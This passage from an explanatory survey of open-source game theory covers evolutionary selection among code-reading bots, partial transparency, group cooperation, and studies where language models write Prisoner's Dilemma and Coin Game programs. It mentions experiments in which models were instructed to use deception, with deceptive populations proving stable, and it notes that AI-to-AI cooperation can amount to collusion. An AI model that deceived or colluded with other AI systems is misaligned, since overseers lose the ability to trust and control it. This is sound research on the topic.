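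If the unsettled proofs fit within the budget, 95.9% of populations of the eight programs reach full cooperation, and the remaining 41 are still defecting at the end. This is probably because DUPOC then cannot exploit DBot and EBot, as it otherwise does while they are common.

Duclaux and colleagues do not assume that full cooperation is desirable, since between AI agents it can amount to collusion.

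### When programs see only part of each other

In the experiments above, every program receives its opponent's exact identity. Duclaux and colleagues also ran the eight programs with a probability for each possible opponent instead. Each program cooperated if the opponents it would cooperate with had a combined probability of at least α, a number that measures its caution. Transparency ran from 0, where the programs received no information about the opponent's identity, to 1, where they received its exact identity.

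Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. In one version, where similar behaviour made programs hard to tell apart, all equilibria at α = 0.8 were mutual defection when transparency was 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. More cautious programs needed more transparency, with thresholds of 0.14 at α = 0.5 and 0.66 at α = 0.9. At α = 1, cooperation required full transparency.

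The success of selection is therefore less reassuring for programs that cannot read one another completely. If they have too little information about one another, selection still ends the conflict between incompatible programs, but usually by leading every program to defect.

### Why these results say little about groups

All of this concerns pairwise play. The programs that survive selection cooperate in every pair, but they may not cooperate as a group. TitForTatBot's rule, for example, covers only one opponent, so its programmer would have to decide how it responds to two.

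Selection itself also works differently in groups, because a DUPOC can no longer treat each opponent separately. Suppose that each DUPOC cooperates only if it proves that everyone else in its group does, and that a population contains only DUPOCs and DefectBots. A DUPOC then benefits only if all the other members of its group are DUPOCs. If 10% of the population are DUPOCs and groups form at random, this happens in:

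- 10% of cases in pairs
- 1% of cases in groups of three
- 0.01% of cases in groups of five.

A rare DUPOC therefore spreads much more slowly in groups than in pairs. If full cooperation gives each player 2 points more than full defection, DUPOC starting from a share of one in a thousand needs about 500 units of time to become common in pairs and about 250,000 in groups of three. A less demanding rule might spread faster, but it would also be easier to exploit. Duclaux and colleagues did not study selection in groups.

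### Programs written by language models

Language models can now write programs for these games, so researchers can study programs that nobody picked in advance. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand such programs. They gave the models 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when all names in the code were scrambled.

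Even programs that are good at reading other programs could cause open triples by misjudging one. Two programs that assess each other make two judgements, while three make six. If each judgement were independently correct with probability 0.88, both would be correct in 77% of pairs, but all six would be correct in only 46% of groups of three.

In the main experiment, two copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. Each copy then saw the other's code and wrote a new program, for ten versions in all. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated this ten times for each combination of three instructions: to maximise one's score, to do so cooperatively, or to do so using deception where it helped.

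In general, all three types scored best against the cooperative type, though the other two exploited it only moderately. The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first version and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which respond to earlier moves. So although the programs could read each other's code, most of the adaptation happened between games, when the models rewrote them.

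Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then applied replicator dynamics to the three types. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative programs was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Unlike in the experiment with the eight programs, selection did not reliably lead to cooperation.

A smaller experiment is more relevant to independently written cooperation tests. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, and suggested ways to analyse the opponent's code, such as searching it for keywords. In each of ten runs, the model wrote two programs independently, and they played 20 rounds against each other. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, both cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases, so nearly all the defections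 happened in the first round or after a round in which at least one program had defected.

These ten runs produced 20 programs, which could form 190 pairs, but only 10 of those pairs played. Running the other 180 would have produced a compatibility graph for programs written by one model, from which open triples could be counted. No game in the experiments included more than two programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner name this as a limitation and suggest testing whether two agents would team up against a third.

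*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also used only two agents. A language model read one agent's code and improved the other's in response. This method quickly found the best outcome in three simple games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In a more complex foraging task, the results remained unstable.

### Strategies written in plain language

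In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) replaced code with short English texts. One player reads the other's strategy, then decides whether to split a sum equally or take all of it. Each pair plays twice, so both players get to decide. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and works out what the deciding player's strategy implies.

Glass published the decisions for nine strategies, so we can count open triples here too, treating mutual sharing as cooperation. Of the 36 pairs, 19 share with each other. These pairs form 80 connected triples, 20 of them open. Two strategies with a common partner share with each other in 75% of cases, compared with 53% of all pairs. Cooperation is therefore more transitive here than among the twelve programs, but Glass also chose the strategies by hand.

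Both ends take everything in only one of the 20 open triples. The strategy in the middle is Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it. One end is Cooperation coalition, which refuses to share with those who share unconditionally. The other is Chivalry, which follows the same rule as TitForTatBot and treats others as they would treat an unconditional sharer. Glass points out that each end punishes what the other requires. The triple has the same structure as the one formed by PrudentBot, DUPOC and TitForTatBot.

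The same disagreement limits the size of compatible groups. The two largest fully compatible groups have five members each and share three of them, including Mirror. One group adds Chivalry and the unconditional sharer, and the other adds two strategies that take everything from the unconditional sharer. Glass's players met only in pairs, so the experiment does not show what either group would do in a game with a single decision for everyone.
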